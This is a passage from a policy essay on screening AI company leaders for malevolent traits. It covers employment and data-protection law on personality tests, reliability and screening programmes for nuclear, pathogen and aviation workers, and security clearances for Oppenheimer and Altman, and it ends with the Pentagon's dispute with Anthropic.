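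California adds further limits. Its employment law explicitly covers psychological as well as medical examinations and, unlike federal law, requires an examination after a job offer to be related to the job. The state constitution also protects privacy against private companies. In Soroka v. Dayton Hudson (1991), a state appeals court considered a test that Target gave to security guard applicants, which included questions about religion and sexual orientation. The court found that Target had not shown enough connection between those questions and the job. The case settled while the state's supreme court was reviewing it, so the decision is not a binding precedent, but it would be relevant to a company that wanted to ask its research chief about sadistic sexual interests.

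A test can also be illegal if it disproportionately excludes people of a particular race or sex, which lawyers call disparate impact. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an employer may need to justify such a test even if it looks neutral. The EEOC concluded that several of Target's tests for professional jobs disproportionately excluded Black, Asian and female applicants, and that Target had not shown that the tests were sufficiently related to the work. A psychopathy test might instead disproportionately exclude men, who tend to score higher and whom Title VII also protects.

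This would matter more if a company tested hundreds of engineers than if it tested one research chief, since a single appointment does not produce a statistical pattern. President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but applicants can still sue. Timmons points out in *Pre-Employment Personality Tests, Algorithmic Bias, and the Americans with Disabilities Act* that companies selling personality tests report that their products do not disadvantage people by race or sex, but that they do not address the effect on people with mental disabilities.

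### Owners who may not count as employees

These protections cover employees and applicants, and a founder who runs the company may be neither. In the Supreme Court case *Clackamas Gastroenterology Associates, P. C. v. Wells* (2003), bookkeeper Deborah Anne Wells had sued an Oregon medical clinic for disability discrimination after losing her job there. The ADA covers only employers with at least 15 employees, and the clinic had that many only if the four doctors who owned it, sat on its board and treated its patients counted as employees.

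By seven votes to two, the court held that the main consideration was control. It adopted six questions from the EEOC:

- Can the organisation hire or fire the person, or set the rules for their work?
- How closely does it supervise them?
- Do they report to anyone higher up?
- How much can they influence the organisation?
- Did the two sides intend, in their written agreements, that the person would be an employee?
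- Does the person share in the profits, losses and liabilities?

No single answer settles whether someone is an employee, and neither does a job title or a document called an employment agreement. The doctors appeared to control the clinic and share its profits, which suggested they were not employees. But they also drew salaries and reported to a personnel manager, so the court sent the case back for further consideration.

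Justice Ginsburg objected in dissent that the doctors were willing to be treated as employees under pension law, and that the bookkeeper was the one who stood to lose. She quoted the government's explanation that the rule excludes the people "most able to control the firm's practices", who are least vulnerable to discrimination.

The same definition of "employee" determines who may sue under the ADA. A hired chief executive whom the directors supervise and can dismiss would probably qualify as one. A founder with enough votes to replace the directors would have a much weaker claim to be an employee, although a salary and an active board might help. If a court decided that such a founder was a proprietor rather than an employee, the ADA would not stop the company from requiring a psychopathy test.

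Legal protection against personality testing would make little practical difference to a founder, because nobody could order the founder to take a test. The directors could ask, but a founder with voting control could refuse and replace them. An ordinary engineer at the same company has legal protection against medical testing, and needs it because the employer has power over them. Investors probably have the best chance of getting a founder to agree, since they could make an assessment a condition of funding while the founder still needs the money.

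### European and British limits

European law regulates the information a test produces as well as the test itself. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart treat data about health, including mental health, as a special category that an organisation may use only on specific legal grounds. A psychologist's report that a candidate had a personality disorder would clearly fall into this category. A questionnaire score for honesty might not, unless the company used it to infer the candidate's mental health.

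Explicit consent is one possible ground, but European regulators doubt that job applicants can usually consent freely, because they may lose the job if they refuse. This argument is less persuasive for a chief executive with several other offers. Even then, the company would have to show that it needed the information and collected no more than necessary.

The GDPR also restricts automated decisions that seriously affect someone and lack meaningful human involvement. This would cover rejections by an AI system that scored candidates' writing for malevolence and turned down everyone above a cutoff. The restriction might still apply if a manager made the final decision but always followed the score. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision when lenders relied on it heavily. Britain relaxed its own rules in the Data (Use and Access)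 Act 2025, but kept tighter ones for decisions based on health and other special-category data.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to job candidates as well as employees, and limit it to inferences from biometric data such as facial expressions and voice. A company therefore could not screen candidates by using AI to check their faces for a lack of distress at violent pictures. The ban would not cover an AI system that analysed the wording of old emails.

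It would still count as high-risk, as do most AI systems that companies use to select or promote people. The Act requires such systems to have human oversight, risk management and records of how they operate. These requirements were to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment has delayed them until December 2, 2027, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026).

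Like the ADA, Britain's Equality Act 2010 generally stops employers from asking about applicants' health before offering them work. But regulations under the Act exclude a tendency to abuse other people physically or sexually from what counts as an impairment. So a British company that rejected someone for a record of violence would have a defence that an American company might lack, although the exclusion does not obviously cover someone who is only cold and manipulative.

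### What a board can do with a willing candidate

Even with a candidate's consent, American directors cannot safely use a clinical test before making an offer. They can still conduct long structured interviews, give integrity tests, check court records and speak to former colleagues. If an outside firm compiles the background report, federal law generally requires the candidate's written permission. After a conditional offer, the directors could add a clinical assessment if they required it of everyone entering the same position and had a defensible reason for any rejection based on the results.

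Little is publicly known about how boards use psychological assessments, because companies rarely disclose them. *Which CEO Characteristics and Abilities Matter?* (Kaplan, Klebanov and Sorensen, 2012) provides some of the best evidence. It examined a consulting firm's assessments of 316 candidates for chief executive at companies involved in buyouts or backed by venture capital. The firm had interviewed the candidates at length and rated them on 30 characteristics. Companies later tended to do better under chief executives with high general ability and strong execution skills, such as working quickly and following through on commitments.

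The ratings covered integrity and respect for others, but the firm did not measure psychopathy or sadism. At least in this sample, investors were already paying for detailed assessments of executives' characters, and executives were willing to undergo them. But investors mainly wanted to know who would run the company well, so they could still choose someone ruthless.

Directors can also write protections into an executive's contract. Sheehy and Boddy (2020), who study how the law might deal with psychopathic managers, suggest combining careful checks before hiring with contract terms that provide for "executive impeachment" and tie bonuses to the company's longevity. They describe their findings as preliminary. An impeachment clause might let directors suspend a chief executive who lied to them or retaliated against a whistleblower. The directors would have to prove the misconduct, which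 is usually easier than proving a personality trait.

This fits the view in *Human resources and employment screening for psychopathy* that companies are justified in removing toxic leaders after they have done harm, but that screening people beforehand raises serious legal and ethical problems. That approach makes sense for most companies, which can recover from a bad chief executive, but less so for a frontier AI developer, where the worst harm might be irreversible. Its directors would have to act on smaller offences, such as misleading the board about a safety test, and the contract would help only if they had the votes to enforce it.

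## Compulsory screening of nuclear workers, pathogen scientists and pilots

The American government requires psychological screening for some jobs, although employment law otherwise restricts it. An employer that tests someone because a federal regulation requires it has a defence under the Americans with Disabilities Act, so Congress or a regulator could remove much of the legal risk for AI companies by making tests compulsory. Whether compulsory screening keeps dangerous people out is less clear, but the screening of nuclear workers, scientists who handle deadly germs and airline pilots provides some evidence.

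### Access to nuclear power plants

Federal rules have governed unescorted access to American nuclear power plants since 1991, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Access Authorization*. The current rule, *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers armed guards, people who enter a plant's protected areas without an escort, and anyone who could affect safety or security electronically, even from another site. This last group is the closest counterpart to an engineer who can alter an AI model's training.

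Applicants first sign a consent form. Investigators then confirm who they are, question their employers from the past three years, check their credit and criminal records, and speak to referees outside their family and household. A licensed psychologist or psychiatrist also gives them a standard test for signs of mental illness or disturbed personality. The personality inventory that a court found Rent-A-Center had used illegally would fit this description.

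The psychologist sets thresholds for the test in advance, and anyone whose answers cross one must have a clinical interview. Reactor operators, armed guards, network administrators and others in critical jobs must have the interview whatever they score. A "reviewing official" at the plant then weighs all the information and decides. The rule specifies who makes the decision and what happens after a bad score, which the proposals for testing AI leaders leave open.

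Observation continues for as long as someone has access. Workers take yearly training in recognising worrying behaviour and must report any they see. The reviewing official then reassesses the person reported and, if there is reason to doubt their reliability, suspends their access during the investigation. Workers must also report their own arrests. A supervisor reviews each worker every year, and those in critical jobs repeat the psychological assessment at least every five years.

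People who are denied access to a nuclear plant, or lose it, can find out why, add information and ask for an impartial internal review, but they can't enter the plant in the meantime. Other plants can learn of the refusal, whereas an AI company would have to keep a candidate's medical test confidential. The psychologists and the staff who handle the files must also pass checks.

Serious sabotage at American reactors is rare, but it is hard to tell how much the psychological test contributes to that, because fences, guards and drug tests could explain it equally well. The scheme has also not stopped every insider. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes an apparent case of sabotage at the San Onofre plant in California in 2012, when engine coolant was found in the oil system of a backup generator.

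The rules may soon loosen. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a June proposal, would replace many detailed security instructions, including some on access, with performance standards.

### The reliability programme for nuclear weapons

The American military has run a Personnel Reliability Program for people who work with nuclear weapons since the early 1960s. A review by Congress's auditors, GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), describes how it worked at the end of the Cold War. Candidates went through a security investigation, a review of their medical and personnel records, and an interview with a certifying official, who decided whether to admit them. The commander of each base was responsible overall. Officials could later suspend people or remove them permanently, though removal was not meant as a punishment. The programme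 also encouraged people to step aside temporarily if stress or illness was affecting their judgement.

A psychological evaluation took place only if officials thought it necessary. *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) listed standardised psychological testing among several recommendations that the military had not adopted. In 1991, the year power plants received their access rule, their guards therefore faced a more formal psychological test than nuclear submarine crews did.

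Abrams also reports that the programme removed 5,128 of its 119,625 members in 1975, or 4.3%. The rate peaked at 5% in 1978 and had fallen to 2.9% by 1990, when the programme was much smaller. Drug abuse accounted for 30% of the more than 66,000 removals over the whole period, and mental, physical or character traits that made someone unreliable accounted for 20%. Most of the rest followed alcohol abuse, negligence, poor attitude or trouble with the law. Abrams thinks the decline was mainly due to the drug testing and "zero tolerance" policy introduced in 1981.

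These figures show that the military was willing to remove thousands of people a year, mostly for things they had done, but not how many of those people were dangerous or how many dangerous people stayed.

Some unfit people certainly stayed in certified jobs. Abrams describes four cases involving certified personnel from about a year at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State. A young marine shot himself in a guard tower. A missile technician suffocated an elderly couple, and police arrested a commander for stabbing two people to death. In January 1990, another missile technician killed two crewmates and a pawnshop clerk before killing himself. Recent reviews of their records had found no reason to remove any of the four.

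Fellow servicemen had seen warning signs in two of the cases. The marine had talked about suicide and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam, but his colleagues thought he was joking. The second technician drank heavily, carried an unregistered handgun and said he was a trained assassin, but none of this reached his superiors. A Pentagon official told GAO that supervisors rarely learned of problems through reports from colleagues. The programme's directive did not require such reports at the time, but the Pentagon was drafting a new version that would.

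### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had prepared and posted the letters alone. He died of an apparently intentional overdose in July 2008, after learning that the Justice Department planned to charge him, so no court tried the case.

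The scientific evidence against Ivins is disputed. The FBI traced the spores to a flask in his care, but PBS's *Secret Reports* notes that up to 419 other people could have had access to the flask or to spores he shared from it. The FBI ruled them out by other means. NPR's *Army Could Have Prevented Anthrax Attacks* (2011) reported that an independent scientific review had found this evidence insufficient on its own to prove that Ivins was responsible. The FBI's conclusion may still be right, but it depends heavily on circumstantial evidence.

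In 2009, the chief judge of the federal court in Washington authorised a second panel to examine Ivins's mental health and the Army's failure to notice his problems. Its nine members, most of them psychiatrists, reported in 2011. According to CBS News' *Panel*, an Associated Press story, they found that Ivins already had a long psychiatric history when he joined the laboratory in 1980. They thought this history would have disqualified him from a security clearance, and therefore from access to anthrax, if the people vetting him had known about it.

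The vetting gave investigators several chances to learn about Ivins's psychiatric history. He left it off his annual medical forms, but he gave investigators the name of a psychiatrist he had seen about a year before he was hired. They never interviewed her or read her records, although he had signed medical privacy waivers. According to NTI, a nuclear security organisation, he also wrote question marks beside items about depression and multiple personality disorder on clearance forms, and nobody asked what he meant. Nobody read his therapists' letters either, because of their "length and illegibility".

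Ivins's conduct had also been alarming. Press coverage quoted in emptywheel's *New Standard for Justice* (2011), a blog post critical of the panel, described two burglaries of sorority houses in the late 1970s and early 1980s and the theft of a fellow researcher's laboratory notebook. In December 2001, after the letters were sent, he secretly tested for spores outside his secure laboratory and did not promptly tell his superiors, according to Scientific American's *A steady stream of clues pointed to Ivins during FBI anthrax investigation*. The Army learned of this, but he kept his access to the strain used in the attacks until November 2007.

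The panel also blamed his colleagues, many of whom saw his condition deteriorate and did not report it. One sign was a black eye from a drunken fall, but he fell in the last months of his career, more than six years after the attacks, so this is weak evidence that reporting would have prevented them. The panel's criticism of the background investigators is stronger, since they could have read his records before 2001.

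The panel went further and said that Ivins's psychiatric history offered "considerable additional circumstantial evidence" that he was the killer. In The Hospitalist's *Use of Psychological Profile to Infer Ivins's Guilt Is Problematic*, the forensic psychiatrist Annette Hanson objected that the panel was using a psychological profile to infer guilt. She also pointed out that the organisation behind the panel had previously worked with the FBI. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) carries a reply that the panel had not applied a bioterrorist profile and that none of its members believed one existed. Hanson's objection still seems fair, because many people have troubling psychiatric records and very few of them carry out anthrax attacks.

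If Ivins was guilty, as the FBI concluded, a thorough reading of his records might have saved five lives. If he was innocent, the same reading would have led the Army to lose a leading anthrax researcher without preventing any attack. In either case, the investigators screening him needed to follow up on what he had already told them rather than use a better psychological test.

### The biosecurity board and psychological tests

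After Ivins died, the American government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity whether everyone who works with the most dangerous germs and toxins should join a national reliability programme. The board advised against it in *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009).

These scientists already had to pass a federal check for criminal convictions, terrorist ties and a few other things, such as commitment to a mental institution. Fewer than 1% failed. The board took this as a sign that laboratories were doing a good job of screening people before they applied. The failure rate may instead have been low because the check looked for problems that few scientists have, even those who are dangerous. Ivins kept his access for years after Congress introduced the check.

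The board debated psychological tests at length and accepted that they often detect major mental illness and had some value in screening airline pilots and elite military units. However, it found no persuasive evidence that they could predict who would misuse a pathogen, and it thought that identifying someone with malevolent intent was "if not impossible, at least extremely difficult". It had similar doubts about credit checks, because nobody had an objective way to judge a person's reliability from their debts.

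The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) pointed out that the rarity of the threat makes prediction even harder. Suppose one scientist in 10,000 is planning an attack, and a test classifies 90% of people correctly. It would flag about 1,000 harmless scientists and still have a one in ten chance of missing the attacker. Malevolent traits are much more common than plans for mass murder, so if AI leaders were screened for these traits, a smaller share of those flagged would be false positives. But most people with the traits would never cause a catastrophe.

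NSABB preferred engaged leadership, careful checks of past work, and a culture in which scientists report worrying behaviour. It warned that a burdensome programme could drive talented people out of the field and isolate those who stayed, which might increase the danger. These concerns are reasonable, but the board also had little evidence for its own remedy. It relied mainly on the opinions of people it consulted, and investigators had not briefed it on how the Army had vetted Ivins.

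The government later adopted something between the board's advice and a full reliability programme. In 2012 it created a "Tier 1" category for the agents most suitable for a devastating attack, including anthrax, Ebola and smallpox. Laboratories that hold these agents must assess people's suitability before granting access, monitor them afterwards, and have procedures for staff to report concerns about themselves or colleagues. The rules do not require a psychological test, but laboratories can choose to use one.

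### Germanwings and the second person in the cockpit

On March 24, 2015, the captain of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked him out and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The captain could not get back in because airlines had strengthened cockpit doors to keep hijackers out after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

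French investigators found that Lubitz had suffered severe depression in 2008 and 2009 and had become ill again in late 2014. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital. Neither Lubitz nor his doctors told the airline. Lubitz risked losing his licence and his income by telling it, and German doctors could face prosecution for breaching a patient's confidentiality.

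Regulators considered changing cockpit rules as well as screening pilots. Within days of the Germanwings crash, Europe's aviation safety agency recommended that airlines always keep two people in the cockpit, with a flight attendant entering whenever a pilot left, as US airlines already required. In 2016 it relaxed this advice and let airlines decide for themselves after assessing the risks. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, and other German airlines dropped the practice in 2017, arguing that it did not make flights safer and could introduce new risks, partly because the cockpit door stayed open for longer.

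Since February 2021, EU rules have required airlines to have pilots psychologically assessed before they begin commercial flying, and to give them access to a support programme. But an assessment at the start of a career cannot detect an illness that develops or returns years later. The American regulator decided against routine psychological testing in 2016, after its expert committee found no convincing evidence that testing would improve safety.

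Europe kept the psychological assessment of pilots and made a second person in the cockpit optional, while the United States kept the second person and rejected routine psychological tests. Pilots crash airliners deliberately so rarely that accident records are unlikely to show which approach is better. The case of Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot who crashed a Germanwings flight in 2015, is also an imperfect guide to malevolence because he was ill. The great majority of people with depression are no danger to anyone.

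The cockpit rule shows that a structural check needs a second person who is able to intervene. A flight attendant could not have flown the aircraft, but could have opened the door for the captain. The second person must also be free to act. Bunn and Sagan describe a 2004 robbery at the Northern Bank in Belfast, where opening the vault required two managers. The thieves took both managers' families hostage and left with £26 million. Any two-person control on AI systems faces a similar difficulty, because a chief executive could get the same compliance without force from an employee afraid of losing their job.

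### Reporting on superiors

In most of these cases, somebody had seen or recorded a warning sign. Schouten's *NC3 Insider Threats* (2019) cites a study of 49 computer sabotage cases in which managers or colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour 97% of the time. Schouten, a psychiatrist who served on the Ivins panel, also argues that many insiders become dangerous only after they are hired, which limits what initial screening can achieve.

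This makes observed conduct look somewhat more useful, compared with tests, than the evidence justifies. The study started with known saboteurs, so it does not show how many harmless employees behave in the same ways. And if a test turns away a future saboteur, nobody finds out. The modest conclusion is that reporting has failed in ways an employer could try to fix, whereas nobody yet knows how to make a test detect malevolent intent.

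Reports also help only if someone acts on them. Bunn and Sagan discuss Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. He had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues and supervisors for years, yet all his formal evaluations were positive. Removing an officer was slow and laborious, and the Army was short of psychiatrists. An AI company might be just as reluctant to lose a brilliant researcher.

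Reporting someone becomes harder the more powerful they are. Schouten describes a survey at a large energy organisation which found that people were less likely to intervene if the colleague who worried them was relatively senior. NSABB made a similar point about students and junior researchers, and recommended telling them from the start whom to approach with concerns about a senior scientist.

The formal schemes also mostly exclude the people at the top. The nuclear plant rule covers people according to their access and duties, and its list of critical jobs includes corporate security managers but no chief executives or owners. A chief executive who never enters the protected area alone and cannot operate its systems may not need screening, despite controlling the budget and the careers of those who do the screening. The reliability programme is compulsory for the crews who would launch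 American nuclear missiles but does not cover the president, who would give the order. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

Pathogen laboratories are a partial exception. NSABB notes that people who own or control a laboratory must pass the federal check each time it renews its registration, at least every three years. The check would not reveal cruelty or manipulativeness in someone with a clean record. But an owner cannot avoid it by replacing the directors, because the government runs the check and a laboratory cannot legally keep the agents without registration.

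## Security clearances for Robert Oppenheimer and Sam Altman

A security clearance is permission from the US government to see classified information. The screening rules for nuclear plants mostly don't cover chief executives, but a chief executive seeking a clearance goes through much the same process as a junior analyst. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, received a clearance in 1943 and lost it in 1954. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, explored getting one and then withdrew.

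### What a clearance examines

Every federal agency that grants clearances must use the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). The 13 guidelines cover subjects including allegiance to the United States, foreign ties, finances, alcohol and drugs, criminal conduct, sexual behaviour and the handling of protected information. Large business interests abroad, unpaid debts, unexplained wealth or a lie on a form can count against an applicant.

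Trained officials at the agency weigh all of this together, considering how serious and how recent any misconduct was, and must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. Someone who is refused can ask for a review. In *ISCR Case No. 25-00050* (Loughran, 2025), a Defense Department administrative judge accepted an applicant's answer to concerns about personal conduct but still denied the clearance because of psychological conditions, so such conditions can be enough on their own for a refusal.

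The guideline on psychological conditions comes closest to describing malevolence. It does not require a diagnosis, and its examples of worrying behaviour include manipulation, exploitation, deceit and chronic lying. But it lists them beside suicidal and paranoid behaviour, as signs that someone's judgement or reliability may be impaired. Officials are trying to predict whether a person will protect secrets and stay loyal. Heavy gambling losses could easily disqualify a kind person, while an executive who enjoys humiliating subordinates might pass if he pays his debts, keeps secrets and answers investigators truthfully.

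These priorities make sense for their purpose, since foreign intelligence services can exploit debts, secrets and divided loyalties. But they are a poor fit for the danger Althaus and Baumann describe, in which a leader who isn't working for a foreign government wants power for himself.

The government can also vet people who never see classified information. The guidelines apply to any "sensitive position", which means a job within or in support of a federal agency that would allow its holder to seriously damage national security. An engineer who maintains an AI system for the military might hold such a position. Proposals to screen AI leaders rest on similar reasoning, since they also focus on the harm a person could do. However, officials vetting someone for a sensitive position would still apply the same 13 guidelines.

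The clearance rules exempt the president, the vice president, members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and other federal judges whom the president appoints. The exemption prevents officials from overriding voters by denying an elected leader a clearance. It also means clearances offer no protection against a head of state who misuses AI, one of the main dangers described in Forethought's report on coups.

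### Oppenheimer's clearance in 1943

General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge of the atomic bomb project, chose Oppenheimer to direct the Los Alamos laboratory. Oppenheimer's wife, his brother and several of his friends had been members of the Communist Party. In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Groves says the project's security officers reported that they "could not and would not clear him".

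Groves read the original evidence himself instead of relying on others' conclusions. On July 20, 1943, he instructed the District Engineer, an Army officer under his command, to have Oppenheimer cleared without delay, whatever his file contained, because he was "absolutely essential to the project". In his account, excerpted in Isegoria's *He had had almost no administrative experience of any kind*, Groves explained that Oppenheimer's potential value outweighed any security risk.

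The decision to clear Oppenheimer worked out well by the project's own standards, since Los Alamos produced a bomb within about two years. But it is an awkward precedent for relying on vetting to restrain the leader of an urgent project, because the man who most needed Oppenheimer could overrule the people vetting him. A government that believed it was in a race to build advanced AI would face similar pressure to overrule its vetters.

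### The revocation in 1954

After the war, Oppenheimer advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the nuclear programme. The commission reviewed his file in 1947 and let him keep his clearance. In 1949 he chaired the advisory committee that opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Lewis Strauss, then a commissioner, strongly supported the crash programme and came to distrust Oppenheimer.

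Strauss became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission in July 1953. Within four days, according to Physics Today's *The Oppenheimer Case* (1954), he had taken steps to start a new investigation of Oppenheimer. That November, William Borden, a former senior congressional aide, wrote to the director of the FBI. His central claim was that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* (Campbell, 1954) describes the letter as making very grave charges about Oppenheimer's character, loyalty and associations. The commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December.

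A three-member board heard the case the following spring. The commission's lawyer could use classified files that Oppenheimer's lawyers were not allowed to read, and the FBI had been listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with those lawyers. The board concluded that he was loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance.

The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) then decided against Oppenheimer by four votes to one. It announced the decision on June 29, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire. Some people had suggested letting the contract lapse, and one commissioner in the majority discussed that option in his opinion. The commission chose instead to issue a public finding that Oppenheimer was unfit.

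There was a real case against Oppenheimer. He admitted lying to security officers in 1943 about a friend who had approached him about passing information to the Soviet Union. Lying to investigators would be a serious problem under today's guidelines too. The majority opinion, quoted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, found "fundamental defects" in his character and noted that no previous board had weighed the evidence against him with sworn testimony. But officials had known about the lie for years, including when they let him keep his clearance in 1947.

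Groves's testimony probably explains the reversal best. When the commission's lawyer asked whether he would clear Oppenheimer "today", Groves said he would not. He thought the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required him to refuse anyone who might reasonably be a danger, whether the chance was 5% or 10%, and no longer let him consider how useful the person was. He was thinking mainly of Oppenheimer's past associations, most of which he had known about in 1943, so his answer changed more because of the new standard than because of new facts.

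Today's rule about resolving doubts is similar to the one Groves described. Under such a rule, someone with a 30% chance of having highly elevated dark traits would fail. This may be acceptable when only access to secrets is at stake. But if the same rule determined who may run a company, it would exclude many harmless people and give people a way to remove rivals by raising doubts about them.

The Atomic Energy Commission insisted that it had attached no importance to Oppenheimer's opinions about the hydrogen bomb. This is hard to believe, because one of the hearing board's four reasons for its recommendation was that it found his conduct in the hydrogen bomb programme disturbing.

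In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision. She found that the process was flawed and broke the commission's own rules. Her order also said the evidence suggested that the commission's leaders were motivated less by concern about secrets than by a desire to discredit Oppenheimer in the debate over nuclear policy.

### Altman's withdrawal from the process

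Altman has often compared the development of advanced AI to the Manhattan Project. The journalist Andrew Marantz said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that this was one reason he and Ronan Farrow had compared Altman to Oppenheimer in their April 2026 investigation for the New Yorker.

Farrow and Marantz reported that Altman had explored getting a security clearance during the Biden administration so that he could join classified discussions of AI policy. This concerned staff at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that was helping to coordinate the process. One wrote that Altman had been trying to raise "hundreds of billions of dollars" from foreign governments and that the United Arab Emirates had recently given him a car. The staffer could think of only one comparable case, that of Jared Kushner, President Trump's son-in-law, and the officials who assessed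 Kushner had recommended against a clearance.

A senior Biden administration official told the New Yorker that Altman's dealings, mainly with the Emiratis, "raised a lot of red flags for some of us". The official added that many people in the administration did not fully trust Altman.

Altman eventually withdrew, so there was no official finding for or against him. The New Yorker did not report why he withdrew, and his reasons may have been unrelated to these concerns. When the reporters asked about gifts from Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who oversees much of the Emirates' investment in AI, Altman said that Tahnoon and other world leaders had given him gifts, but he would not say what Tahnoon had given him. He said OpenAI's policy required everyone, including him, to disclose to the company any gift from a potential business partner.

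The staffer's concerns fall under the guideline on foreign influence. They have nothing to do with cruelty, and little to do with the lack of candour that OpenAI's board cited when it briefly dismissed Altman in 2023. Many heads of AI companies would face similar questions, because training the largest models is so expensive that several developers have sought funding in the Gulf. A refusal on these grounds would reflect how the industry raises money more than an executive's character.

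Altman seems to have lost little beyond access to the classified discussions when he withdrew from the process. He remained in charge of OpenAI, and in February 2026 he announced that the American military would use its models. A clearance only controls access to classified information, so it gives the government no power to decide who runs a private company.

Kushner's case also shows that a bad assessment may matter little if the applicant has a powerful supporter. He received a top-secret clearance in 2018, and the New York Times reported the next year that Trump had ordered officials to grant it despite their concerns. Trump had earlier denied any involvement. If the report is right, Trump overrode officials' concerns about Kushner roughly as Groves had done for Oppenheimer, though the case that Kushner was indispensable was much weaker.

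### Whether governments vet AI executives

No government appears to require the head of a frontier AI developer to hold a clearance simply because of that position. The nearest American rule is *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* in the Code of Federal Regulations. A company that needs classified information for government work must have a "senior management official" with a clearance, and the company itself must have a record of integrity and lawful conduct and not be under too much foreign control or influence. According to *NISPOM Creates New Requirements for Senior Management Officials*, a summary by the law firm Blank Rome, these requirements became federal regulations in 2021, and the government has signalled that it will hold the officials accountable for meeting them.

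An AI company that never does classified work can avoid the clearance process entirely. The government assesses a parent company and its subsidiary separately and does not always require the parent to be cleared, so a developer that does classified work might keep its chief executive out of the process by putting that work in a subsidiary with a different manager. If that manager lost their clearance and nobody suitable replaced them, the company could lose its classified contracts but could still train models for other customers.

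Recent American proposals have focused on models and staff. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a Trump administration framework as de facto licensing of AI models. The administration had not published the framework as of mid-October 2026, so its exact scope was unclear. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) argues that AI companies could keep hiring the world's best researchers without endangering national security if they vetted people according to risk. This would screen more employees for foreign influence, a traditional concern, but would not test anyone for malevolence.

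China has restricted AI executives more directly. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterwards. The authorities reportedly feared that travellers would reveal secrets, or that the United States would detain an executive as a bargaining chip. These restrictions could make it harder for an executive to defy the state, but they don't keep cruel people out of the job, and they increase the power of a government that might itself misuse AI.

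### Vetting as a political weapon

Security clearances remained open to misuse after Oppenheimer's case. In April 2025, Trump ordered agencies to revoke any clearance held by Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency who had contradicted Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The order accused Krebs of abusing his government position. It also suspended clearances at organisations associated with him, including SentinelOne, the security company where he was an executive. Krebs resigned from the company a week later. The government had no formal power to dismiss him, but it could penalise the company for employing him.

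In 2026 the Pentagon used a different power against Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post summarising the court's opinion, traces the dispute to Anthropic's contracts, which barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". It refused, and on March 3 he determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered that Claude be removed from military systems within 180 days.

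The designation judged a company rather than a person, but it shows how courts treat a finding that someone who controls advanced AI cannot be trusted, when the officials who made it are also in a dispute with that party.

Courts have so far disagreed with each other. A federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was retaliation against Anthropic. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continuing to use Claude was a security risk. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was part of that risk.

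The government reasonably argues that a military may not want to rely on a system its supplier can restrict or alter, but it could have addressed this by buying from another supplier. In its request for a rehearing, covered in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also says that the secretary skipped the notice and opportunity to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with the California court's. On November 20, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably rehear the case.

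Anthropic could at least ask judges to examine the Pentagon's reasons. A person who loses a clearance usually has less protection, because the adjudicative guidelines create no right to go to court and, since the Supreme Court's decision in Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988), judges have rarely considered whether a refusal was justified. If Congress based the vetting of AI executives on the clearance system, an executive who had fallen out with the government might be unable to challenge the result. A safer scheme would give the decision to people who neither buy AI for the government nor answer to those who do, and would let a court review their evidence. Bank regulators already judge executives' integrity under rules that allow appeals.

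## How bank regulators judge the character of chief executives and owners

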